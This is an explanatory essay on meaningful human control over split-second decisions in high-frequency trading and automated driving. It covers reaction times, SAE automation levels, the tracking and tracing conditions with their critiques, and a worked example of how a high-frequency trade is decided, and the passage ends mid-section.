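# Meaningful human control of split-second decisions in high-frequency trading and automated driving

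## Two kinds of machine that act faster than people

In high-frequency trading and automated driving, computer programs make decisions with real consequences faster than any person could approve them. A trading program can send an order to a stock exchange millionths of a second after a price moves. A self-driving car's software turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking within tenths of a second. Both systems operate among people who never chose to use them, such as other investors in the market and pedestrians on the street.

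The question for both is whether people can still control such machines in a sense that matters morally and legally. Researchers call this meaningful human control, which is control strong enough that a system acts on the relevant human reasons and some person can rightly answer for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons in the early 2010s. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, put speed first among the ways AI challenges human control. Their example is a partly automated car that meets a situation it cannot handle and leaves its driver too little time to react. They also warn against overrating human control, since a machine, unlike a human driver, cannot be drunk.

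Speed is also a problem for the law. Chesterman (2020) notes in *Move Fast and Break Things* that trading programs are in theory subject to the same rules as the human brokers who start them. In practice, their speed makes new kinds of disruption and manipulation possible, and exchanges have looked for ways to slow them down. Chesterman considers many of these problems practical rather than conceptual, but doubts that slowing the machines will solve all of them.

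### Orders and the order book

An exchange is a marketplace, now a computer system, that matches buyers and sellers of shares and other financial products. An order is an instruction to the exchange to buy or sell a certain quantity, usually at a stated price or better. If the exchange can't immediately match an order that has a stated price, it adds the order to the order book, its running list of unfilled orders.

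Suppose the order book for a company's shares holds offers to sell 200 shares at £10.02 and 300 at £10.03, while the best offer to buy is £10.00. The two-pence gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread. A buyer who orders 250 shares at whatever price is available gets 200 at £10.02 and 50 at £10.03, which raises the lowest selling price to £10.03. So trading moves the price, and a very large order, or a faulty program that keeps repeating a small one, can move it a long way.

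Exchanges commonly use price-time priority, which fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, trace this rule to the era of human trading. People on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. They applied "earliest" only roughly, but a computer that processes messages one at a time applies it exactly, so a lead of a few millionths of a second is enough to win. This matters most when a price has just changed elsewhere. A firm whose old offer is still in the order book wants to cancel it, other firms want to trade against it before the cancellation arrives, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first.

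### Algorithmic and high-frequency trading

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which takes its definitions from European Union law, defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer program sets individual features of an order with limited or no human intervention. Those features include whether to send the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Software that only passes an order on to an exchange does not count. The category is still wide enough to include trading that does not depend on microseconds. For example, a pension fund that wants to sell a million shares can use a program to split the sale into small orders and spread them over an afternoon.

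High-frequency trading is a subset of algorithmic trading that depends on very short delays and involves sending and cancelling very many orders. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry describes the technique as combining equipment that cuts delay, a system that generates and sends individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages to the exchange. The equipment may include the firm's own computers inside the exchange's data centre, an arrangement called co-location. Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique* reproduces one of the legal thresholds for the message rate, an average of at least two messages per second in a single financial instrument, which is about 61,000 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

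### The levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels. The examples below come from an SAE chart (2022).

| Level | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning | Drives |
| 1 | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | Drives and supervises the feature |
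| 2 | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | Drives and supervises the feature |
| 3 | A "traffic jam chauffeur" | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | A local driverless taxi | Nothing, within the conditions the system is designed for |
| 5 | The same, everywhere and in all conditions | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems below Level 3 are driver assistance. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the human driver must supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. According to PAVE (2026), an American campaign for public education about automated vehicles, the person in the driver's seat at Level 2 is driving even with both feet off the pedals, while at Level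 3 that person is not driving until the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is supposed to pay attention is still driving.

Level 3 is the awkward case because the person may stop driving but must be ready to start again. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main change in SAE's 2021 revision of its standard was clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

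Each SAE level describes a driving feature, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. The levels do not rank machines by speed. Automatic emergency braking can act before the driver does, but it is classed as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and then leaves the driving to the human. An early SAE summary, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "technical rather than legal", and a level does not settle who is to blame for a crash.

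### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position and applies to both fields. A human is in the loop if they must approve each action before it happens. At some trading firms, a program draws up the orders and a trader authorises them before they go to the exchange. The nearest equivalent in a car is a feature that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it.

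A person who is "on the loop" watches a system act by itself and can step in. The driver of a car with Level 2 driver assistance has this job. So does a trader who watches an algorithm's orders and losses on a screen and can switch the algorithm off.

People are out of the loop when nobody approves an action and nobody can stop it. The passenger in the back of a Level 4 taxi is out of the loop when the car brakes for a cyclist. Everyone at a high-frequency trading firm is out of the loop for each individual order.

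Whether a trader is on the loop or out of it depends on what counts as an action. A trader can be out of the loop for each of 61,000 messages but on the loop for the day's trading as a whole. A demand to "keep a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which action the human must approve.

Approving a decision is also different from making it. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, notes that some firms may argue that they do no algorithmic trading because a trader signs off the orders. ESMA rejects this argument because a program has still determined the price, quantity or timing. The briefing is not binding, but its reasoning seems right. At two messages per second, a trader could perhaps press a button for each one but would have no time to judge any of them.

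### How fast people are

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested about the easiest response there is, having 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on the left or right of a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after subtracting the delay of the monitor and mouse. The researchers then used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long each person needed to start the movement, and subtracting that left about 131 milliseconds for noticing the signal. Older people noticed the signal as fast as younger people but were slightly slower to move the finger, which added about half a millisecond per year of age.

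These figures are close to the fastest people can react, because the participants knew what was coming, had a finger on the button and had nothing to decide. Driving is harder. MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which people with no prior view of the scene needed up to 600 milliseconds to detect a hazard and react to it. It puts the time attentive drivers need to physically avoid a hazard at about 1.5 seconds. Reaction time depends heavily on expectation. A driver who knows when and where a signal will come can move a foot from the accelerator to the brake in roughly 0.7 seconds, while estimates for an object that suddenly moves into the car's path run from about 1 to 1.5 seconds, with shorter times in more urgent situations.

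Driving software reacts faster than people, though not by a huge margin. The experimental driving system in *SWIFT* (2026) takes about 110 milliseconds on its fast path to turn new camera images into a command. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that a driverless race car built for a student competition needed 277 milliseconds from end to end. Trading systems are much faster. On the derivatives exchange Eurex, around ten firms respond to market data in under three microseconds (millionths of a second), according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025).

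| Response | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A person notices a signal on a screen | 0.13 seconds |
| A person presses a button on seeing it | 0.21 to 0.23 seconds |
| A driver brakes for an unexpected hazard | 1 to 1.5 seconds |
| Driving software issues a command | Tenths of a second |
| A high-frequency trading program sends an order | Millionths of a second |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The driver's time includes moving a foot, for example, while the time for *SWIFT* ends with a command. But the differences in speed are too large for this to explain. The driving software is perhaps four to fourteen times as fast as a surprised driver, and the fastest trading programs are about eighty thousand times as fast as a person pressing a button. An attentive driver can still respond to a danger that takes four seconds to develop, but a trader, however attentive, cannot catch a single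 bad order on its way to the exchange.

### When people can act on a fast machine

A person who cannot keep up with a machine's individual decisions may still be able to influence the machine at another time. It helps to separate three time scales: during the decision, while the system runs, and before use.

A trader can do nothing during the decision, but other software can act fast enough. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* describes the "hard blocks" that ESMA expects of trading firms, which automatically stop any order that breaks a set limit. The block works in microseconds, without human action. People chose the limit beforehand, perhaps months earlier, and their control is only as good as that choice. On the road, by contrast, a driver who is already watching can sometimes brake or steer before a mistake becomes a crash.

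While the system is running, people have minutes or hours to intervene. Under the ESMA guidance, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control function should monitor it in real time, and an alert may lead them to stop using it in one market or altogether. The operator of a driverless taxi fleet can take its cars off the road when a storm comes in. These interventions come too late to prevent the first bad order or wrong turn, but they can prevent later ones if somebody notices the pattern and has the authority to act on it.

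People have time to think before the system is used, when they design it, test it and set its limits, and when a car's manufacturer decides in which conditions the system may drive at all. But people must decide in advance what the machine should do in situations nobody has yet seen, and their work can go out of date. EU rules require trading firms to test an algorithm before deployment and again after any material change, and ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

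Galaz and Pierre (2017), in *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast*, conclude that information in financial markets now moves too fast for people to detect and respond to it. The measurements support this conclusion for individual orders. However, the measurements do not show that people have lost control of the market or the car, because people can also act an hour into the trading day or a year before the car's first journey. Whether acting at those times gives people control over a decision that nobody saw being made depends on what control requires.

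## What meaningful human control requires

### From weapons to other machines

Campaigners first demanded meaningful human control over weapons that, after launch, select and attack targets without further human input. They argued that a machine could not reliably tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require. They also argued that leaving a decision to kill to a machine was wrong in itself, however capable the machine, and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible when a machine killed the wrong people. Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons, drew these objections together in the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so morally responsible for them. It developed this principle in briefing papers in 2014 and 2015.

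Governments took more interest in the principle of meaningful human control than in calls to ban autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this partly to how easy the idea is to understand. Officials without technical knowledge can talk about human control, so the term gave states a common language. But states did not agree on what it meant, and weapons designers could not tell which requirements followed from it.

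A human presence was clearly not enough. In 2015 the defence researchers Horowitz and Scharre described a weapon operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but has no information on which to base a refusal. Writers disagreed about what would be enough. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought that proper planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures could be enough, even if nobody took part in the attack itself.

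In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approached the dispute by first asking the older question of when people control their own actions, and then asking when they control a machine.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an influential compatibilist theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Compatibilists hold, against some other philosophers, that people can be responsible for their actions even though every action has causes, as long as the causes are of the right kind. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responsibility for an action requires "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process that led to the action must be responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it must lead the person to recognise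 strong reasons for or against acting and, at least sometimes, to act on them. Second, the process must be the person's own.

An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to go out. He is not responsible for staying in, because the process that keeps him indoors does not respond to the reason he recognises. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons quite flexibly, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she knows that she has handed the decision to a random process.

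The coin resembles a trading program or a driving system because someone knowingly relies on a process whose individual results they do not choose. For fast machines, it matters more that Fischer and Ravizza judge a process by how it would work in other situations, rather than by whether the person could have stepped in and stopped it. An experienced driver who brakes before she has time to think can have guidance control over her braking, provided that the same habit would not have made her brake on a clear road.

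Fischer and Ravizza ask whether one mind responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anybody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can ask the same of people and software together because they treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. Their tracking condition covers responsiveness, their tracing condition covers ownership, and both are necessary.

### The tracking condition

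*Tracking* means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate people from the outcome. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify that it does.

To respond to a reason, a machine has to change its behaviour when the reason changes, but it does not have to understand the reason. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes.

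The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Applied to a car that must detect children on the road, his idea gives two requirements:

1. If there were no child on the road, the car's software would not register one.
2. If there were a child on the road, the software would register one.

Both requirements concern situations that may never have occurred, so a good record is not enough to show that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It answered correctly by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

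A system under meaningful human control has to track both the facts and the human reasons that bear on them. Suppose a council lowers the speed limit outside a school. A car that detects every child there but keeps to its old speed is tracking the facts but missing a reason. Software that works with probabilities can meet the standard without being perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

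A fatal crash in 2016 shows how this condition can fail. The software of a car in automated mode classified a large white lorry ahead as part of the sky. The driver still had strong reasons to avoid the lorry, but they had no effect on what the car did. A trading program would fail in the same way if its price feed froze and it kept buying, because it would be responding to a price that no longer reflected the market.

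### The tracing condition

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The name "tracing" comes from cases in which responsibility for an action goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, he would not be responsible, and we would look for the person who drugged it.

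With complex machines, any of a large number of people may have made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the systems that steer airliners away from each other when they come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system but can override it. The pilot's real duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow a pilot to do what a pilot ought to do. If the pilot neglects this check and later has no way to avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that neglect. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed and the pilot did not, responsibility traces back to that person. The designers have a duty to build the system so that its users can check it.

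The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose that the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Together they have both kinds of understanding, but no individual satisfies the condition. The same split could occur at a trading firm, between a developer who knows that a model has only been exposed to calm markets and a trader who is responsible for its losses but thinks that it works in any market.

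Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if the road layout keeps them apart. A city could, for example, run a driverless shuttle of this kind in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. The shuttle stops for everything it can meet there. The head of operations keeps it in its lane because she knows that it could not cope with a cyclist and that people would rightly blame her if she sent it onto an ordinary street. Both conditions hold, even though nobody touches the brakes on any journey. If the barrier beside the lane came down, tracking would fail even with the same software, because control depends on the whole arrangement and not just on the vehicle.

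Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war, has the weapon under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is guilty.

### Control without intervention

Neither condition requires a person to approve, watch or stop anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens, through technology that acts later. This makes their account the natural test for split-second systems. If control required approval of each action, every high-frequency trading program and every automatic brake would count as out of control, and we could not use that standard to distinguish well-run systems from reckless ones. Airbags would also count as out of control,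 because they inflate before anyone could approve it, yet few people regard them that way.

Signing a document beforehand may seem to give someone control in name only, since nobody chose the particular trading order or the particular swerve. Wood (2025) replies to a strong version of this objection for weapons, the hardest case, and argues that limits on a weapon's operation and targets can preserve clear lines of control and responsibility. This holds even if nobody supervises the weapon when it attacks, Wood argues, as long as people set those limits in advance.

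This seems right in principle, but a lot depends on the limits and on the people who set them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves criticise Roorda for assuming that existing military procedures would be enough. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
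- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators are trained

An official rule can make a general responsible for all this without helping the general understand it. The criticism that humans have control in name only is therefore fair only where a system's limits are so wide that they rule nothing out, or where the person who approved them could not have said what they were for. Tracing helps find someone to blame afterwards, but it also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes beforehand.

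### Braking now and getting home safely

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but there are usually several reasons for a single movement of the steering wheel. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged them on what they call a proximity scale. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early so as to be rested the next day, and do well in her profession. The intention to steer right is proximal, meaning simple and close in time to what the car does. The plan to get home safely is more distal. The reasons of other people, such as the lawmakers who set the speed limit, are further along the scale than the driver's own plans.

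The scale makes it possible to state rules for conflicts. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports a simple pair that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

In one illustration, Lucy is on her way home in an automated car and asks to drive herself. Her request conflicts with nothing, so the car hands over control. A few minutes later, there is an obstruction ahead and Lucy is not slowing down. Her use of the pedals now conflicts with getting home safely, so the car takes back control to prevent a collision. Lucy has less direct influence over the car than she would in an ordinary one, but on this account the arrangement is under more meaningful human control.

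Trading firms already have something similar. When an automatic limit blocks a trader's order, the firm's more distal aim of staying solvent overrides the trader's immediate wish to buy.

The rules are only a sketch, and a more distal reason is not necessarily more important. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a road whose markings forbid crossing the centre line. If the law counts as the most distal reason, the car must either stay behind or pass within its own lane, even if moving into the empty opposite lane would be safer for the cyclist. Somebody has to judge whether that is the right result, because the scale doesn't settle it.

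### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, tried to bring tracking and tracing closer to engineering practice. Through structured discussion, they asked what kinds of solution would satisfy the two conditions and sorted their ideas into four properties, with worked examples from driving and hiring. The list does not rest on a comparison of systems with and without these properties.

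The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which covers where and how a car ought to drive itself as well as where it can. For a simple tool like a hammer, common sense is enough to tell people that it can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. For an automated car, designers have to write down the reasons at stake, such as avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence, and then find ways to keep the car within the domain. Some boundaries are easy to enforce, such as restricting the car to a mapped area. Moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to decide when to depart from them, and sometimes to decide against using the system at all.

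Second, people and software need compatible representations of each other and of the situation. It is dangerous if a driver believes the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge. Designers also have to decide how much the software should represent. For a pedestrian, position and direction of movement may be enough, or the car may also need to estimate age and intention.

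The third property concerns the match between what people can do and what they must answer for. In the formula that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt from earlier work,

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or bear responsibility beyond their authority. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with full authority over the car but almost no ability to control it. A manager who approves a hiring program's recommendations without looking at the candidates is in much the same position.

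Finally, explicit links must connect what the software does to the decisions of people who know they are morally responsible. In practice, this means logging decisions about design, policy and use so that others can inspect them later. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that someone have the right understanding.

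The third property is hard to reconcile with control without intervention, because it includes a reasonable mechanism for overruling the system. Withdrawing the whole algorithm is one way of overruling it, and a trader has time for that, though no split-second system could have the property if it required overruling each decision. Read this way, the inequality implies that people who could not have acted in time should not bear responsibility for failing to do so. For fast machines, responsibility has to lie with the people who chose the limits, since they had time to decide.

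### Which reasons, and whose?

Tracking depends on the "relevant" reasons, and critics have closely questioned which reasons those are. Veluwenkamp distinguishes two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Much of the writing on meaningful human control equates reasons with intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake because it separates the account from its own foundation. A drug addict acts on powerful motivating reasons, but we say that she lacks control because she cannot respond to her normative reasons to stop.

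The choice matters in practice because a program that carries out a trader's plan to manipulate a price tracks the trader's motivating reasons but not the normative reasons against the plan. The unlawful commander's weapon raises the same difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it satisfies the tracking condition, but it is hard to see how it could on Veluwenkamp's reading.

Veluwenkamp then draws out a further problem. Some of those who use the account hope to learn who is responsible for a machine by finding out whose reasons it tracks. But many moral theories, classical utilitarianism among them, hold that normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. If a crash would cause suffering, that is a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator alike. A car that responds to it gives no clue as to which of them should answer for the car. Veluwenkamp sees three ways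 out:

- reject those moral theories, which many people would find costly
- return to motivating reasons, and find some new support for the account
- leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition

Veluwenkamp prefers the last option. It seems to give up the least, because tracing already identifies a person by what they understand, not by whose wishes the machine follows.

This still leaves open whose reasons should take priority when people disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the answer depends on the setting and that society has to decide it. An automated car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. Two people can therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a given car meets them. This means the conditions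 don't provide a neutral measure of control, but the same would probably be true of any test of control over morally serious decisions.

Kozlovski notes that the legal meaning of "meaningful human control" is still vague and contested, and cites Robbins among others. "Meaningful" can describe the control, as it does in the 2018 account. It can also describe the person, who may need a licence or special training to count, or the thing under control, on the view that humans should keep certain important decisions for themselves. "Human" may refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the people affected by the system. For example, a cyclist who makes eye contact with a driver has some influence over what the car does next, and loses it if nobody is driving. "Control" may refer to control of the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the places where people may use the system.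 A company's claim to have meaningful human control is not definite until the company says which of these meanings it intends.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

The most recent objection, from Kozlovski, would apply even if everyone agreed on which reasons counted. It draws on axiology, the theory of value, and on the theory of rational choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that even after someone has weighed all the reasons, two options can be unequal without either being better. In his example, someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are not equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it need not. Kozlovski calls such cases *reasons underdetermination* and believes that they are common.

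If so, a system can identify every relevant reason and still have no best action to take. Kozlovski finds that none of three existing proposals solves this problem. Veluwenkamp's restriction to normative reasons does not help, because those are the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain excludes some reasons but leaves hard choices among the rest. The proximity scale would work if each reason had a precise value, but there may be no common unit for measuring them. In Kozlovski's example, an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages must weigh justice against expedience. A program could calculate the ideal punishment, but its precision would be artificial.

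Tracing is also weakened, at least where it depends on explanations. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cites A's age. If the reasons did not favour A over B overall, the explanation is true but does not justify the choice, and the doctor who acts on the recommendation cannot properly answer for it.

Kozlovski mentions several possible responses but leaves their development to future research. One is to adopt, somewhat arbitrarily, a more precise standard. Another follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. A third is to design the system to make no recommendation in such cases. A hiring program can do this, but a moving car can't, because continuing at the same speed is also a choice.

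For split-second systems, this suggests deciding in advance. A large sell order can go out quickly, which moves the price more, or slowly, which leaves the seller exposed for longer if the market falls. There may be no best balance between the two, but a firm can still choose one, record who chose it and why, and hold that person accountable. The lack of a best balance is perhaps less damaging to tracing than Kozlovski suggests, as long as a person makes the choice and the designers do not hide it in a default setting.

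### Making the conditions testable

A theory that requires control people can "demonstrate and verify" needs a method for doing both. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Suryana (2026) tries to develop one for cars, from choosing reasons to measuring results.

Suryana first interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday situations with no clear ethical answer, such as overtaking a cyclist. The reasons they gave depended heavily on context, and several usually applied at once, from general norms down to details of handling the car. Suryana then translated such reasons into a form software can process. The resulting program works alongside a car's existing motion planner, so engineers need not build a new controller. In one version, it scores each path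 the car could take against the reasons of each person involved, combines the scores, accounts for the balance between the people, and selects a path.

This lets an engineer test tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the car's path changes. But combining the scores assumes that the reasons can be compared on one scale, which Kozlovski disputes. Whoever sets the weights also makes the moral choice that the theory leaves to society. The advantage is that people can inspect the weights and argue about them.

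The rest of the dissertation deals with measurement. Suryana studied what users of Tesla's driver assistance reported about safety, trust and responsibility, and ran driving-simulator experiments. The behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters between driver and car, but not tracing. This is expected from the definitions, since tracing concerns what a person understands about a machine and about their own position, and two people can press the same pedal at the same moment with very different understandings. A firm therefore can't prove from its vehicle logs or order records alone that its system is under meaningful human control, and someone also has to ask the people involved what they understand.

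Suryana regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a system eventually reaches. In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control."

### Questions to ask about a fast system

If control comes in degrees, asking where it is weak is more useful than asking whether it exists. The following questions apply equally to a trading algorithm and a driverless car.

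1. Which action do people claim to control? It may be a single order, a day's trading or the decision to put a fleet on the road, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.
2. Whose reasons should the system respond to, and who decided which of them take priority in a conflict?
3. What would the system have done if the facts or the reasons had been different? A long record of good results does not answer this, but tests with a frozen price feed or a cyclist in an unexpected place might.
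4. Who understands the system's limits, and does the same person know that they will have to answer for it? If the reply contains two names, one for each half of the question, tracing has probably failed.
5. At the time for which people hold that person responsible, did they have the information, the time and the authority to do anything?
6. If conditions move outside those that people had in mind when they set the limits, who or what will notice, and how much can the system do before then?

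## How a high-frequency trade is decided

People at a high-frequency trading firm make nearly every choice that shapes an order days or months before the trading program sends it. The program only checks whether the conditions they specified are met.

Suppose the lowest offer to sell a company's shares in London is £10.02, for 200 shares, and the highest offer to buy is £10.00. The shares usually rise and fall with the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. On another exchange, the price of a futures contract that tracks the index jumps by 0.3%. The offer at £10.02 is now too cheap, and a fast enough program can buy the shares before the seller withdraws the offer.

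### From a price change to a trade

The new futures price first has to reach the program. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre and about 300 through air. If the two exchanges' computers are 40 kilometres apart, the price takes at least 200 microseconds to arrive by fibre and about 133 by microwave radio. Firms spend heavily to save this time. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links between market centres, trans-oceanic cables and even space on the rooftops of exchanges.

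The fastest firms on Eurex have under three microseconds for everything their own equipment does. Light travels only about 600 metres through fibre in that time, so a computer a kilometre away could not compete, however fast it was. An ordinary processor running at three billion cycles per second completes about 9,000 cycles in that time. Some firms therefore build the algorithm into the circuits of a specialised chip, which avoids the delays of running software.

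The program then computes a signal, which is a number that tells it whether to trade. A very simple one estimates the new value of the share as

v = p(1 + βf),

where p is the share's last price, f is the change in the futures price, and β is how strongly the share usually responds. The program buys if v is higher than the asking price by more than a margin c. If p is £10.01, halfway between the best prices, and β is 1, then v is about £10.04. That is two pence above the asking price, so with a margin of one penny, the program buys.

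Next, the program prepares an order for 200 shares at £10.02. It marks the order "immediate or cancel", so the exchange will cancel any part it cannot fill at once. An automatic pre-trade check compares the order with the firm's limits, and the equipment sends it.

At the exchange, the order passes through three stages. A gateway checks that the message is valid, applies the exchange's own risk checks and translates the message into an internal format. A sequencer merges the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for each share. The matching engine takes messages from this queue one at a time, trades or stores each order, and reports the result. Because the matching engine can't process messages about the same share in parallel, exchanges do as much of the work as they can before that stage.

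| Step | Equipment | Approximate delay | What people decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price change arrives from 40 km away | Fibre or microwave link | 133 to 200 microseconds | Which links and data to pay for |
| The program computes a signal | Specialised chip or fast server | Under 3 microseconds for this and the next two steps, at the fastest firms | The strategy, β and c |
| The program forms an order | The same | Included above | The largest order size and the type of order |
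| A pre-trade check tests the order, and the firm sends it | The same | Included above | The limits |
| The exchange matches the order | Gateway, sequencer, matching engine | Often tens of microseconds or more | The exchange's rules of priority |

The program responds only to the facts its designers chose. If the futures price jumped because somebody mistyped an order, the program would still buy unless a designer had thought of that case.

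Traders prepared trades in advance before high-frequency trading existed. Jonathan Hall was a trader before he joined the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he recalls setting up several possible trades before the release of economic data such as American employment figures, then rushing to execute the one that fitted the news. He says no sensible person now expects to make money systematically this way. As programs outperformed human traders at it, investors moved their money to the programs, and the human traders left.

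### How much trading works this way

Whether algorithms do most of the trading on financial markets depends on the market, on what one counts, and on whether one includes all algorithms or only the fast ones.

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, studied trading from late 2012 to late 2014. They found that automated systems, both slow and fast, took part in nearly 80% of the volume in currency futures but only about 38% in agricultural futures.

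ESMA used two methods to measure high-frequency trading in 100 European shares in May 2013. The first counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, which accounted for 24% of the value traded, 30% of trades and 58% of orders. This left out banks that also trade at high frequency, so the second counted every firm whose orders in a share were very short-lived, which gave 43% of value, 49% of trades and 76% of orders. By both methods, high-frequency traders sent most of the orders but made less than half of the trades, because they cancel so many of their orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote in 2010 that estimates of high-frequency trading in American shares were typically 50% of volume or higher.

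These official figures are more than ten years old, so they are better evidence of how much markets differ than of today's levels. Aquilina and colleagues describe most major markets as almost entirely electronic, but this doesn't show how much of the trading is done by algorithms, because a person who clicks a button to buy is also trading electronically.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

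Economists use the term "latency arbitrage" for the profit from winning a race to accept an out-of-date offer. This profit was hard to measure for a long time because ordinary market data record only events that change the order book. An order that arrives too late leaves the book unchanged, so only the winner of the race appears in the data.

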